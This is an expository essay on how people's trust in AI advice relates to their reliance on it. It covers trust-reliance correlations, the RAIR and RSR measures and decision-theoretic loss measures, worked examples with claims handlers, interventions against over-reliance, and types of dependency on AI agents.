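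Most of those studies were about alarms and other older automation. Studies of AI advice tend to find somewhat higher correlations. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, gave 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care, read advice from a language model and chose again. Among the 146 who had first disagreed with the AI, and so could switch to its answer, scores on a new set of trust items correlated at 0.35 with switching.

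*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance. Its 208 participants read eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. But they answered the trust questionnaire after the task. Anyone who had opened the evidence and found that it supported the AI would have had a reason both to use its verdicts and to report trusting it. So the correlation could partly reflect what people learned during the task, rather than an effect of trust on their decisions.

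The paper reports a positive overall correlation between trust and agreement with the AI (0.425), but negative correlations within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This could happen if the groups had very different levels of trust and agreement, but the paper found no significant differences in either. The average of the three group figures, weighted by group size, is −0.29, which is exactly the overall correlation the paper gives between trust and use of the evidence. The group figures may therefore belong to that relationship, in which case they don't contradict the 0.425.

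The kind of trust may matter too. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision before and after talking to an AI. Of the dimensions of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance (standardised coefficient 0.209). Participants' views before the conversation were a much better predictor (0.479).

Srinivasan and Thomason seem to contradict the evidence that trust predicts reliance only weakly. They found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between the trust people reported after one problem and whether those people switched to the AI's answer on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

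The very high correlations are between trust ratings and switch fractions, not between individual people's trust and behaviour. The researchers pooled all participants' decisions, grouped them by trust rating from 0 to 10, and calculated the switch fraction at each rating. This averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose every rating is equally common, and the switch fraction rises steadily from 30% at a rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10. The correlation is then 1 between the eleven ratings and their switch fractions, but only 0.19 between ratings and individual decisions.

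These results are compatible because trust can have a steady effect on how often people switch, while one employee's trust score can still be a poor predictor of what that employee will do next. The pooled figures also don't show whether people switch more as their own trust rises, or whether some people trust and switch more than others throughout.

### Why people rely on systems they don't trust

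Ana distrusts her agent but uses it for everything because of her deadlines. Ibrahim and colleagues write that trust guides the intention to rely, but people also want to save time, reduce their workload and avoid risks.

The evidence for workload, the most obvious explanation, is mixed. Patton cites several studies in which people relied more on automation as their tasks got harder, and a few in which they relied less. She found a handful of experiments that varied workload and measured both trust and reliance, but their results disagreed. In one, a heavier load raised trust and compliance, but reliance was highest under the lighter load. Another found no effect on trust or reliance.

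Her own experiments suggest that the load has to be noticeable to affect reliance. Making a warehouse-management task harder didn't change how often people used automation. In a task about detecting hostile ships, with four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In a third experiment, people's perception of the task's difficulty influenced their use of automation. *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people supervising a robot, also found some reliance at low trust. A line fitted to participants' ratings predicted a self-reported reliance of 3.27 on an 11-point scale even at the bottom of the trust scale.

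Self-confidence matters because people usually compare the system with themselves. Patton follows earlier researchers in subtracting self-confidence from trust. Suppose two analysts both rate their trust in an agent at 6 out of 10, but one rates her own ability at 8 and the other at 3. The differences are −2 and +3, so the second analyst is more likely to use the agent, even though a trust questionnaire would give both the same score. In Patton's first experiment, people used automation more when they had higher trust and lower self-confidence. Self-confidence can be inaccurate, so an analyst who overrates her own forecasts could reject an agent that she rightly thinks is quite good.

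People sometimes rely on AI because they have no alternative. A student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* said of being stuck at two in the morning, "AI is my only option". Baier's customers who kept buying from a shop they no longer trusted were in much the same position.

Asking a person can also be socially uncomfortable. The eight graduate students in that study trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. Similarly, a new analyst might be sure that her manager understands claims reserves better than the agent does, but ask the agent anyway because she doesn't want her manager to know she has forgotten what a reserve is.

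Patton cites a theory by Hoff and Bashir that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide, or can't tell how much the automation is helping. Participants in an experiment can usually reject the advice without serious consequences, but an employee with a quota often can't, and may never learn whether it was right. If the theory is correct, trust could predict reliance even less well at work than in experiments.

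### Would better measures close the gap?

One could object that the correlations are low because the measures contain a lot of random error. The correction that gave −0.74 for trust and distrust works here too, with each measure's reliability in place of its alpha (1 would mean no random error). With an observed correlation of 0.25, a reliability of 0.90 for the trust scale and 0.60 for the behavioural measure, the corrected correlation is

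0.25 / √(0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.34.

Trust would then account for about 12% of the variation in reliance instead of 6%. With the same reliabilities, Patton's average correlation of 0.15 would rise to 0.20, which is still low.

The objection is much more serious for studies that record one decision per person. Whether someone switches once depends on the case, their attention and luck, so the reliability could be very low. If it was 0.20 in the health-advice study, where the trust items had an alpha of 0.94, the observed correlation of 0.35 would rise to about 0.81 when corrected for unreliability, and trust and reliance would look like nearly the same thing. The actual reliability is unknown because it can't be estimated from one decision per person. Recording more decisions per person would raise it. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, eight decisions that correlate at 0.20 with one another have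 a combined reliability of 0.67.

So single-decision studies can't show that trust is only weakly related to a person's general tendency to rely. But the corrected correlation estimates the relationship we would find with perfect measures. An employer who wants to know who will accept the agent's next wrong figure has to predict a single act from an ordinary questionnaire, so the uncorrected correlation is the relevant one.

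Another objection comes from Ajzen and Fishbein, whose sequence from beliefs to behaviour Lee and See adopted. They argued that a general attitude is a poor predictor of a single act, and that an attitude should be as specific as the behaviour it is used to predict. A woman's opinion of swimming on Tuesdays is a better guide to whether she will swim this Tuesday than her opinion of exercise. Likewise, researchers shouldn't expect trust in "AI" to predict whether someone accepts a particular claims total.

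Kopka and colleagues provide some support for this, because their participants also completed two more general questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | What it is about | Correlation with switching |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to Trust Scale | Technology in general | 0.07 |
| Jian's scale | A technological system | 0.24 |
| New trust items | The health advice they had just read | 0.35 |

The correlations rise as the questions become more specific, as Ajzen and Fishbein would predict, although with 146 people the margins of error for 0.24 and 0.35 overlap considerably. Srinivasan and Thomason also note that earlier studies found no link between people's general propensity to trust and their reliance on AI. Their own question was about one AI and one type of task, and participants answered it just before the next problem.

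A good match explains some of the gap, but even the most specific items here left about 88% of the variation in switching unexplained before any correction for error. Making questions more specific can also turn them into questions about the behaviour itself. Participants answered one of the new items, "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", after they had decided whether to follow that advice. "Are you going to accept this figure?" would probably predict even better, but it measures an intention rather than trust.

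### Asking people how they rely

If trust is a poor guide to reliance, researchers can ask people about reliance directly. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, developed a questionnaire that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. A usage log might show no difference between Chen, who checks everything, and Dee, who files receipts without looking, but Chen would presumably score high on cautious use and Dee on thoughtless use.

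*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how competently people use generative AI, reports that the researchers found the four factors in 800 responses, then tested them on another 730 and on 1,173 from a second problem-solving activity. The alpha for the whole questionnaire was high, at 0.84, but the four scores are more useful than a total because thoughtless and reflective use are different kinds of use.

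A companion paper, Hou et al. (2025), reports that critical thinking mediates the effect of trust on these behaviours and is associated with more reflective, cautious and collaborative use and less thoughtless use. This suggests that two people with the same trust in AI could rely on it differently, depending on how critically they think. A correlation between trust and how often people accept outputs would not show this difference.

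The questionnaire has limitations for an employer. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) points out that it doesn't link the behaviours to how well the task turned out, so cautious users could still have accepted more errors than thoughtless ones. It also depends on self-reports, which can differ from what people actually delegate, and thoughtless users may be the least likely to have noticed what they were doing. Hou and colleagues add that the patterns depend on the context, and that technical tasks such as coding may produce different ones. Scores from students solving problems may therefore not apply to an analyst preparing a claims report.

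Answering a questionnaire might also change the behaviour it is meant to predict, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. An employee who has just answered "I am wary of the AI" may read the next report more carefully. This would be a problem for an employer who surveyed staff and then planted errors a month later to see whether staff caught them.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether completing a trust questionnaire changes how people use an AI. The 149 participants judged patterns in abstract figures with an AI's help. Some completed the questionnaire before the first block of tasks and others before the second, and it was either short or long. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often participants agreed with the AI or how long they took. This is reassuring, but with about 75 people on each side of a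 comparison, the experiment would have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation about two times in three.

Trust again had notably low correlations with reliance. Participants' level of agreement with the AI instead matched the reliability the researchers had told them it had, a pattern known as *probability matching*. This can make people less accurate. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a person has no information of her own. If she always agrees with the AI, she will be right 80% of the time. If she agrees on a random 80% of questions and picks the other answer on the rest, she will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

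## When reliance is appropriate: definitions, formulas and a worked example

How much someone relies on an AI doesn't show how well they rely on it. Suppose two employees each disagree with an AI on 40 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 30 of them. Both employees switch to the AI's answer 30 times, so both have a switch fraction of 75%. One switches on exactly the 30 questions the AI got right, and gets all 40 correct. The other switches on 20 of those and on all 10 the AI got wrong, and gets 20 correct.

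Telling good reliance from bad takes a standard for when a person should switch, and researchers use several.

### Three views of the same decisions

In this example, a claims handler decides whether a policy covers each of 100 claims. For each claim, she answers yes or no, sees an AI's answer, and then gives her final answer. Her first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 50 claims and both wrong on 10. On 30 claims only the AI is right, and she switches to its answer on 24 of them. On the remaining 10 only she is right, and she keeps her answer on 4.

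In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of judging such decisions. Ten experiments used what they call the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows the review's label for each combination and the number of the handler's claims that fall under it.

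| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Claims | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
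| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

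The traditional and appropriateness views differ over the ten claims that the handler and the AI both got wrong. On the traditional view, these count as over-reliance because her final answer was the AI's wrong answer, even though it was her own answer too.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), who developed the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, exclude cases where the person's first answer agrees with the AI's advice, because agreement alone doesn't show reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them for the same reason. Schemmer and colleagues also consider the first answer for an ethical reason, since it is worse for an AI to talk a doctor out of a correct diagnosis than to repeat a mistake the doctor had already made.

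However, leaving these cases out can miss mistakes that the AI contributed to. If the handler was unsure about a claim and would have checked the policy again, an AI that agreed with her wrong answer may have stopped her from checking. The traditional view counts that mistake. It also doesn't require a record of her first answer, which few workplaces keep.

The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, concerns how far a technology sways people's final decisions, for better or worse. It uses odds ratios instead of proportions, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Under this view, any switch to the AI's answer counts as over-reliance, including those on the 24 claims where the handler was right to change her mind. A reader who applied the definitions from three papers could therefore count 16, 6 or 30 cases of over-reliance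 in the same handler's work.

### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues measure the appropriateness of reliance with two numbers. For yes-or-no questions, they are:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = cases in which the person rightly switches to the AI's answer / cases in which only the AI was right at first
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = cases in which the person rightly keeps her own answer / cases in which only she was right at first

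The claims handler has a RAIR of 24/30 = 0.80 and an RSR of 4/10 = 0.40, so she usually accepts good corrections but often accepts bad ones too. A perfect score is 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach that in practice because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot. Neither formula can be used when the insurance analyst hands her agent a whole report, because both require her own answer before she sees the AI's.

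The simpler measures for the same 100 claims are:

- switch fraction = (24 + 6) / 40 = 75%
- agreement with the AI = (50 + 10 + 24 + 6) / 100 = 90%
- accuracy = (50 + 24 + 4) / 100 = 78%

Her rate of over-reliance depends on which view is used. The AI was wrong on 20 claims, and she gave the wrong final answer on 16 of them, so the traditional rate is 16/20, or 80%. On the appropriateness view, the rate is 6/10, or 60%, which is 1 minus her RSR. Her rates of under-reliance differ even more in proportion. She gave the wrong final answer on 6 of the 80 claims that the AI had right, so the traditional rate is 6/80, or 7.5%. The appropriateness view counts only the 30 of those claims on which she needed correcting, so the rate is 6/30, or 20%.

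Easy work also changes some of these numbers but not others. If the office sent her another 100 claims so simple that she and the AI got them all right, her agreement would rise from 90% to 95% and her traditional under-reliance would fall from 7.5% to 3.3%. Her RAIR and RSR would stay the same. This is correct because she would be no better at deciding when to follow the AI.

### Good judgement and a worse score

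The AI alone is right on 80 of the 100 claims and the handler alone on 60. Together they get 78 right. She would have got 80 right by accepting all of the AI's answers, even though her RSR would then have been zero.

She has some ability to tell good advice from bad. She switched on 80% of the disagreements in which the AI was right and on 60% of those in which it was wrong. If she had switched on 30 of the 40 disagreements at random, she would have averaged only 75 correct answers. But she was right in four of the ten cases where she overruled the AI. With yes-or-no questions, overruling the AI raises her score only if she is right more than half the time.

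Schemmer and colleagues turn this into a test. A person adds something to the AI if

RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*,

where *IA* is the number of cases in which only the person was right at first and *CA* is the number in which only the AI was. For the handler, the left side is 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.20 × 30 = 6. She rescues four claims from the AI's errors and spoils six that it had right, which accounts for the two-point gap between 78 and 80. The test compares her only with the AI. To see whether the AI helps her, one has to compare the 24 claims on which it corrected her with the 6 on which it misled her, and there the answer is clearly yes.

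Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The handler does not meet this standard, although she made the right choice in 28 of 40 disagreements. The standard is demanding, and some systems make it impossible to meet. If an AI is better than the person on average and its errors are random, she does best by accepting all its advice, which only matches the AI's performance alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore limit their definition to tasks in which a good share of the errors follow a pattern. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) similarly notes that when an AI is much better than the people using it, blind acceptance is likely to do about as well as careful evaluation.

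Perfect discrimination doesn't guarantee a good result either. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations are so easy to check that both of them always know when it is right. They accept those answers and do the rest themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Both rely on the AI as well as anyone could, so the difference between their results comes entirely from their own skill.

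### Reasonable beforehand, wrong afterwards

All of these counts depend on how a decision turned out. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and think it is the wrong standard. They describe a task in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, and it is the one in 100,000 that is wrong, she has over-relied by this standard, even though rejecting the answer would have been foolish.

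They also describe two bank customers who submit identical loan applications and receive the same AI prediction. One later repays and the other defaults. If reliance is judged by the outcome, the loan officer was right to rely on the AI for one customer and wrong for the other, although nothing she could have seen distinguished them.

Their alternative is *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate when a person accepts the AI's answer whenever she should expect it to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. This fits ordinary judgements of blame better. If an operation goes badly, nobody would criticise the patient for having chosen the best surgeon in the country.

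It is hard to decide what she should have expected, because that depends on which information she is supposed to use. If she used only past accuracy, she would be justified in accepting every answer from whichever party had been more accurate. She might also know that the AI makes more errors on certain kinds of case. Or she might know that it rarely approves a claim wrongly but often rejects one wrongly, and so check only the rejections. An employee who accepted a claims total larger than her firm's annual revenue couldn't defend herself by citing the agent's excellent record, because the error was obvious.

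### How much people rely, and on what

The claims handler scores lower than the AI, which suggests that she should have accepted more of its answers. But the AI was also wrong on 16 of the 22 claims she got wrong, so on the traditional view her main problem is over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this contradiction in published experiments and proposed a way to resolve it in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

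They treat a person's switch fraction as a probability and call it her *reliance level*, so the handler's reliance level is 75%. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. That decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one. A person over-relies if her level is higher and under-relies if it is lower.

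The score of this rational decision-maker is the *benchmark*. The *baseline* is the score from always trusting the same party, whichever is better, so for the 100 claims it is 80. Guo and colleagues split the gap between the benchmark and a person's actual score into two parts:

- *reliance loss* = benchmark − the best score possible at her reliance level
- *discrimination loss* = the best score possible at her reliance level − her actual score

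Reliance loss comes from accepting too many or too few of the AI's answers, while discrimination loss comes from accepting the wrong ones. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

The right standard for judging the handler depends on what she could have known. If the files contained enough evidence to settle every claim, a rational handler would have followed the AI on 30 disagreements and kept her own answer on 10, for a score of 90. If her only clue was her own hunches about when to switch, a rational handler would have accepted the AI's answer every time, because the AI was right on six of the ten claims even where her hunch was to keep her own answer.

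| | The files settle every claim | Her hunches are the only clue |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance level | 75% | 100% |
| Benchmark | 90 | 80 |
| Best score possible at 75% reliance | 90 | 78 |
| Her score | 78 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 2 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 0 |

If the files could have settled every claim, she relies on the AI as often as she should but on the wrong claims, and might benefit from training to spot its errors. If she had only hunches, she uses them as well as anyone could at her level of reliance, and her employer should tell her to stop overruling the AI. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the framework resolves the contradiction only if researchers know what information was available to her, which is easier to establish in an experiment than in an office.

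Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI's advice on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They suspected that explanations hadn't helped because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues also found that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by considering their opinions alongside its advice. The participants therefore had almost no chance of outperforming the AI, however they relied on it.

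The main analysis treated nearly every case as unique and its outcome as knowable, which gave the rational decision-maker something close to hindsight. This benchmark, which corresponds to the middle column of the table, could exaggerate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which makes the benchmark less demanding, and reached the same conclusions.

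### Stakes and the cost of checking

The framework measures loss in payoffs rather than in the number of errors, so it can account for stakes. This matters for Dee, whose agent misfiles 5 of every 1,000 expense receipts. She could catch those errors only by checking, which takes time.

Suppose that a check takes half a minute and always catches an error, and that a misfiled receipt wastes five minutes. Checking all 1,000 receipts would take 500 minutes and save 25. More generally, a check is worthwhile if

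probability of an error × cost of an error > cost of a check.

With an error rate of 0.5%, a half-minute check saves as much time as it takes, on average, when an error takes 100 minutes to fix. Errors in Dee's receipts take far less time than that. If the agent paid invoices instead, and each wrong payment took three hours to recover, she should check every payment, even at the same error rate.

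The error rate matters just as much. If one wrong receipt got through in every 20 instead of every 200, the break-even point would fall from 100 minutes to 10. If each error wasted 20 minutes, accepting the output unchecked would be over-reliance with the worse agent but sensible with the better one. An employee who accepted everything unchecked could therefore stop over-relying without changing her habits, because her employer had bought a better model. A colleague who kept checking everything would start to waste time, and one who kept doing the work by hand could become under-reliant.

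Two things complicate the calculation at work. First, checks miss some errors. If Dee's checks caught only half of them, the break-even point would double to 200 minutes. Second, Dee spends time on the check, but somebody else usually deals with the misfiled receipt. She therefore has little reason of her own to check, and whether she over-relies can depend on whose time one counts.

### Appropriate and calibrated reliance

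Dee's reliance is well calibrated across the receipts as a whole, because she leaves the agent alone where it is accurate and mistakes do little harm. Her reliance is still inappropriate in five individual cases when judged by outcome.

Reliance can be calibrated across many tasks but inappropriate in individual cases, or the reverse. Suppose the agent gets 95% of claims totals and 60% of forecasts right, and the analyst gets 80% of forecasts right by herself. She accepts all its totals and does all the forecasts on her own, so her reliance closely follows the agent's reliability. But out of 100 totals and 100 forecasts, she accepts 5 wrong totals and rejects about 60 correct forecasts. A careless colleague who accepts ten forecasts in a week when the agent happens to get all ten right has relied appropriately ten times, but his reliance isn't calibrated.

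When nothing distinguishes an AI's good outputs from its bad ones, it is usually best to rely on all of them or none, and to switch only when the AI's record or the stakes pass a threshold such as Dee's. Calibration doesn't require probability matching, which means agreeing with the AI exactly as often as it is right and can lower accuracy. When something does distinguish good outputs from bad ones, a person should rely more on the AI in the cases where it tends to be right. Using that evidence improves both calibration and case-by-case decisions.

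An employer can estimate calibration from an agent's error rate and a usage log. To judge individual cases, the employer needs to know which outputs were right and, for RAIR and RSR, what the employee would have answered alone. RSR is harder to estimate when the agent is very accurate, because there are few errors to count. If Dee would have filed four of the five misfiled receipts correctly herself, her RSR would be based on only four of the 1,000 cases, and catching one more error by luck would raise it by 0.25.

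Experimenters avoid this problem by showing participants far more errors than the AI would usually make. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, but chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. This gives enough errors to measure RSR, but a participant who sensibly expected the AI to be right most of the time would appear to over-rely on it.

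### What interventions change

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing*, designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. They used three designs, described in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), in which people had to ask for the AI's advice, answer first and then revise, or wait before the advice appeared. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But as Schemmer and colleagues point out, Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance without considering under-reliance. People may have become better at rejecting bad advice, or may just have rejected more advice of every kind.

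Researchers also make people answer first when measuring RAIR and RSR, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used some version of this method. The control groups in those 20 experiments had therefore already received a mild form of cognitive forcing.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both kinds of error in people advised by a language model, GPT-4o. The 400 participants each answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, before and after seeing the model's advice. The researchers made the LSAT advice wrong about half the time. A control group saw ordinary advice. The others saw advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it, advice with the model's less certain words highlighted, or an argument from which they had to work out the answer themselves.

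| LSAT questions | Accepted correct advice (RAIR) | Rejected wrong advice (RSR) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

The ratio is the rate of accepting correct advice divided by the rate of accepting wrong advice, so 1 means people accept both equally often. Highlighting and implicit answers both made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. RAIR also fell in both cases, but those falls could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and it had no comparable effect in the jar task. If any movement towards the advice counts as accepting it, leaving out the final number in that task raised the rejection of wrong advice from 0.15 to 0.43 but cut the acceptance of correct advice from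 0.91 to 0.67.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose highlighting lowered the claims handler's RAIR by 0.14 and raised her RSR by 0.18, as it did on the LSAT questions. She would reject about two more of the AI's ten wrong answers and about four more of its 30 right ones. Her over-reliance would fall, but her accuracy would also fall, from 78% to roughly 76%.

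The ratio can also mislead, because people can score high by accepting very little advice. Someone who accepted 10% of correct advice and 5% of wrong advice would have a ratio of 2, higher than the handler's 1.33 (0.80/0.60). But on the same 100 claims, that person would get about 62 right, compared with the handler's 78.

Bo and colleagues also define appropriate self-reliance more broadly than Schemmer and colleagues, whose RSR counts only cases in which the person was right at first. On the LSAT questions, which have five options, Bo and colleagues also counted people who kept one wrong answer instead of switching to another. Participants were right at first only 36% of the time, so many of those counted as rightly relying on themselves must have been wrong. The two definitions coincide on yes-or-no questions, because when the person and the advice disagree, one of them has to be right.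 For the jars, the measured amount of reliance also depended on the definition. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of cases if any movement towards it counted, but in only 32.7% if they had to adopt it almost completely.

Explanations, another popular remedy, have produced mixed results. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 participants, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 0.30 to 0.39 and left RSR almost unchanged, at 0.72 and 0.69. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image-classification experiment with 126 participants, explanations shown with confidence scores made people better at rejecting wrong advice but worse at accepting correct advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links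 to sources were associated with less over-reliance.

A single score for appropriate reliance would hide these differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

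The same intervention can also improve some people's reliance and worsen others'. In a study by He and colleagues, some of the 249 participants took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes on logic questions. Participants who had overrated themselves had relied too little on the AI, and after the tutorial they relied on it somewhat more appropriately. Those who had underrated themselves then relied on it less appropriately, perhaps because learning that they were better than they had thought made them feel superior to the AI. People also can't easily notice their own reliance mistakes. In Bo and colleagues' study, which used LSAT questions, participants gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the model than after right ones.

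Raees and Papangelis classed the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments as novices, and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. Novices on a hard task rarely start with the correct answer and have little basis for spotting the AI's errors. An experienced claims handler would start with the correct answer more often and be better able to spot errors, but might also be quicker to overrule an AI that was right.

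## Dependency as a condition: what happens when the AI is taken away

Suppose Chen checks everything his AI agent produces. In one month it gives him 200 figures, 12 of them wrong, and he accepts the 188 correct ones and fixes the rest. His reliance on the agent is appropriate. But when the agent goes down for two days, he gets almost nothing done.

Chen's problem is dependency, a word people use for at least three conditions that can occur separately. One resembles addiction, with craving, distress without the system, and failed attempts to cut down. An employee who has a chatbot reword every two-line email and keeps resolving to stop is dependent in this sense, even if they would send the emails on time without it.

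Dependency can also involve a loss of skill, whether or not the person misses the agent. For example, an analyst who used to build claims forecasts from scratch may no longer remember how to adjust them for late claims.

Dependency can also be structural, meaning that no workable alternative to the system remains. Suppose the insurance firm once had three analysts, who together prepared the quarterly reports in a week, and now has one analyst and an agent. If the agent goes down in the week the reports are due, she would miss the deadline even if she writes as well as ever and stays calm, because the reports would take her three weeks by hand.

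| Kind of dependency | What happens when the agent goes away | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction-like | The person is distressed and wants it back, even if the work gets done | Help with cutting down |
| Loss of skill | The person does the work worse than before | Practice without the agent |
| Structural | The work doesn't get done in time, however skilled the person is | More time, more staff or a second supplier |

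Chen's two lost days could be due to lost skill, a workload that no one could handle by hand, or both. A training course would help him only if he has lost skill.

### Goals and alternatives

The structural sense of dependency predates AI agents. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) proposed that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it cares about the goals the other helps it reach, and falls with how easily it could reach them elsewhere. His theory is about people and groups, so in an office it applies most naturally to the firm's dependence on the company that supplies its AI agent.

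Even when an alternative exists, dependency is greater if switching to it would be difficult or expensive. Emerson gives the example of an employee, who is less dependent on her employer if she could take another job with little difficulty or expense. Likewise, a firm that could switch to another agent overnight is less dependent on its supplier than one that would first have to spend four months rebuilding its templates.

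In Emerson's theory, a supplier's power over a firm equals the firm's dependence on the supplier. This power exists even if the supplier never uses it, so a supplier that has never raised its prices may still be able to double them.

A firm can reduce its dependence on a supplier by caring less about the goal, for example by replacing four reports a year with one, or by developing alternatives, such as a second supplier or staff who still write some reports by hand. It can also try to make the supplier more dependent on it, perhaps by joining with other customers to negotiate. Emerson distinguishes these remedies from what he calls *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Managers who persuade themselves that a price rise was fair will feel better about it, but the firm remains just as exposed to further rises.

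Castelfranchi and Falcone made a related distinction in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998). They hold that someone who delegates a task must believe either that she needs the other party (*strong dependence*) or that she is better off delegating than not (*weak dependence*). Chen is strongly dependent, while Dee is weakly dependent because she could file her expense receipts herself but saves time by letting the agent do it.

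By this definition, nearly everyone who chooses to use an agent is at least weakly dependent on it, since they would otherwise have no reason to delegate. Weak dependence isn't a problem in itself, but it can become strong dependence without any single decision causing the change. The analyst delegates each report because it is quicker, and when colleagues leave, the firm sees no need to replace them.

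### Six questionnaires

Most questionnaires on AI dependency are based on addiction rather than on Emerson's theory of dependence. The Generative AI Dependency Scale, presented in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Dependency* (Goh, Hartanto and Majeed, 2025), has the largest development sample of these, with 1,333 participants from the United States and Singapore across six studies. The studies identified three factors: cognitive preoccupation (persistent thinking about AI and an urge to use it), negative consequences (harm to performance and confidence) and withdrawal (discomfort when access is limited). Scores were fairly stable over a week (test-retest reliability of 0.87).

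Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026), in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, found the same three factors among 640 people in Turkey. But 48 of them said they didn't use AI, and the withdrawal scores of those 48 are hard to interpret.

*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDep-22, a scale that combines addiction theory with research on technology acceptance and *cognitive offloading* (handing mental work to an external tool). The scale has four factors: emotional dependence, functional dependence (feeling unable to do tasks unaided), cognitive dependence (leaving the thinking to AI) and loss of control.

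*GAI Dependence Scale* (Zhang, Leng and Xu) lists 19 items about generative AI (GAI), derived from interviews with 30 people about what over-dependence looks like. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) instead adapts the Internet Addiction Test, a 20-item questionnaire from 1998.

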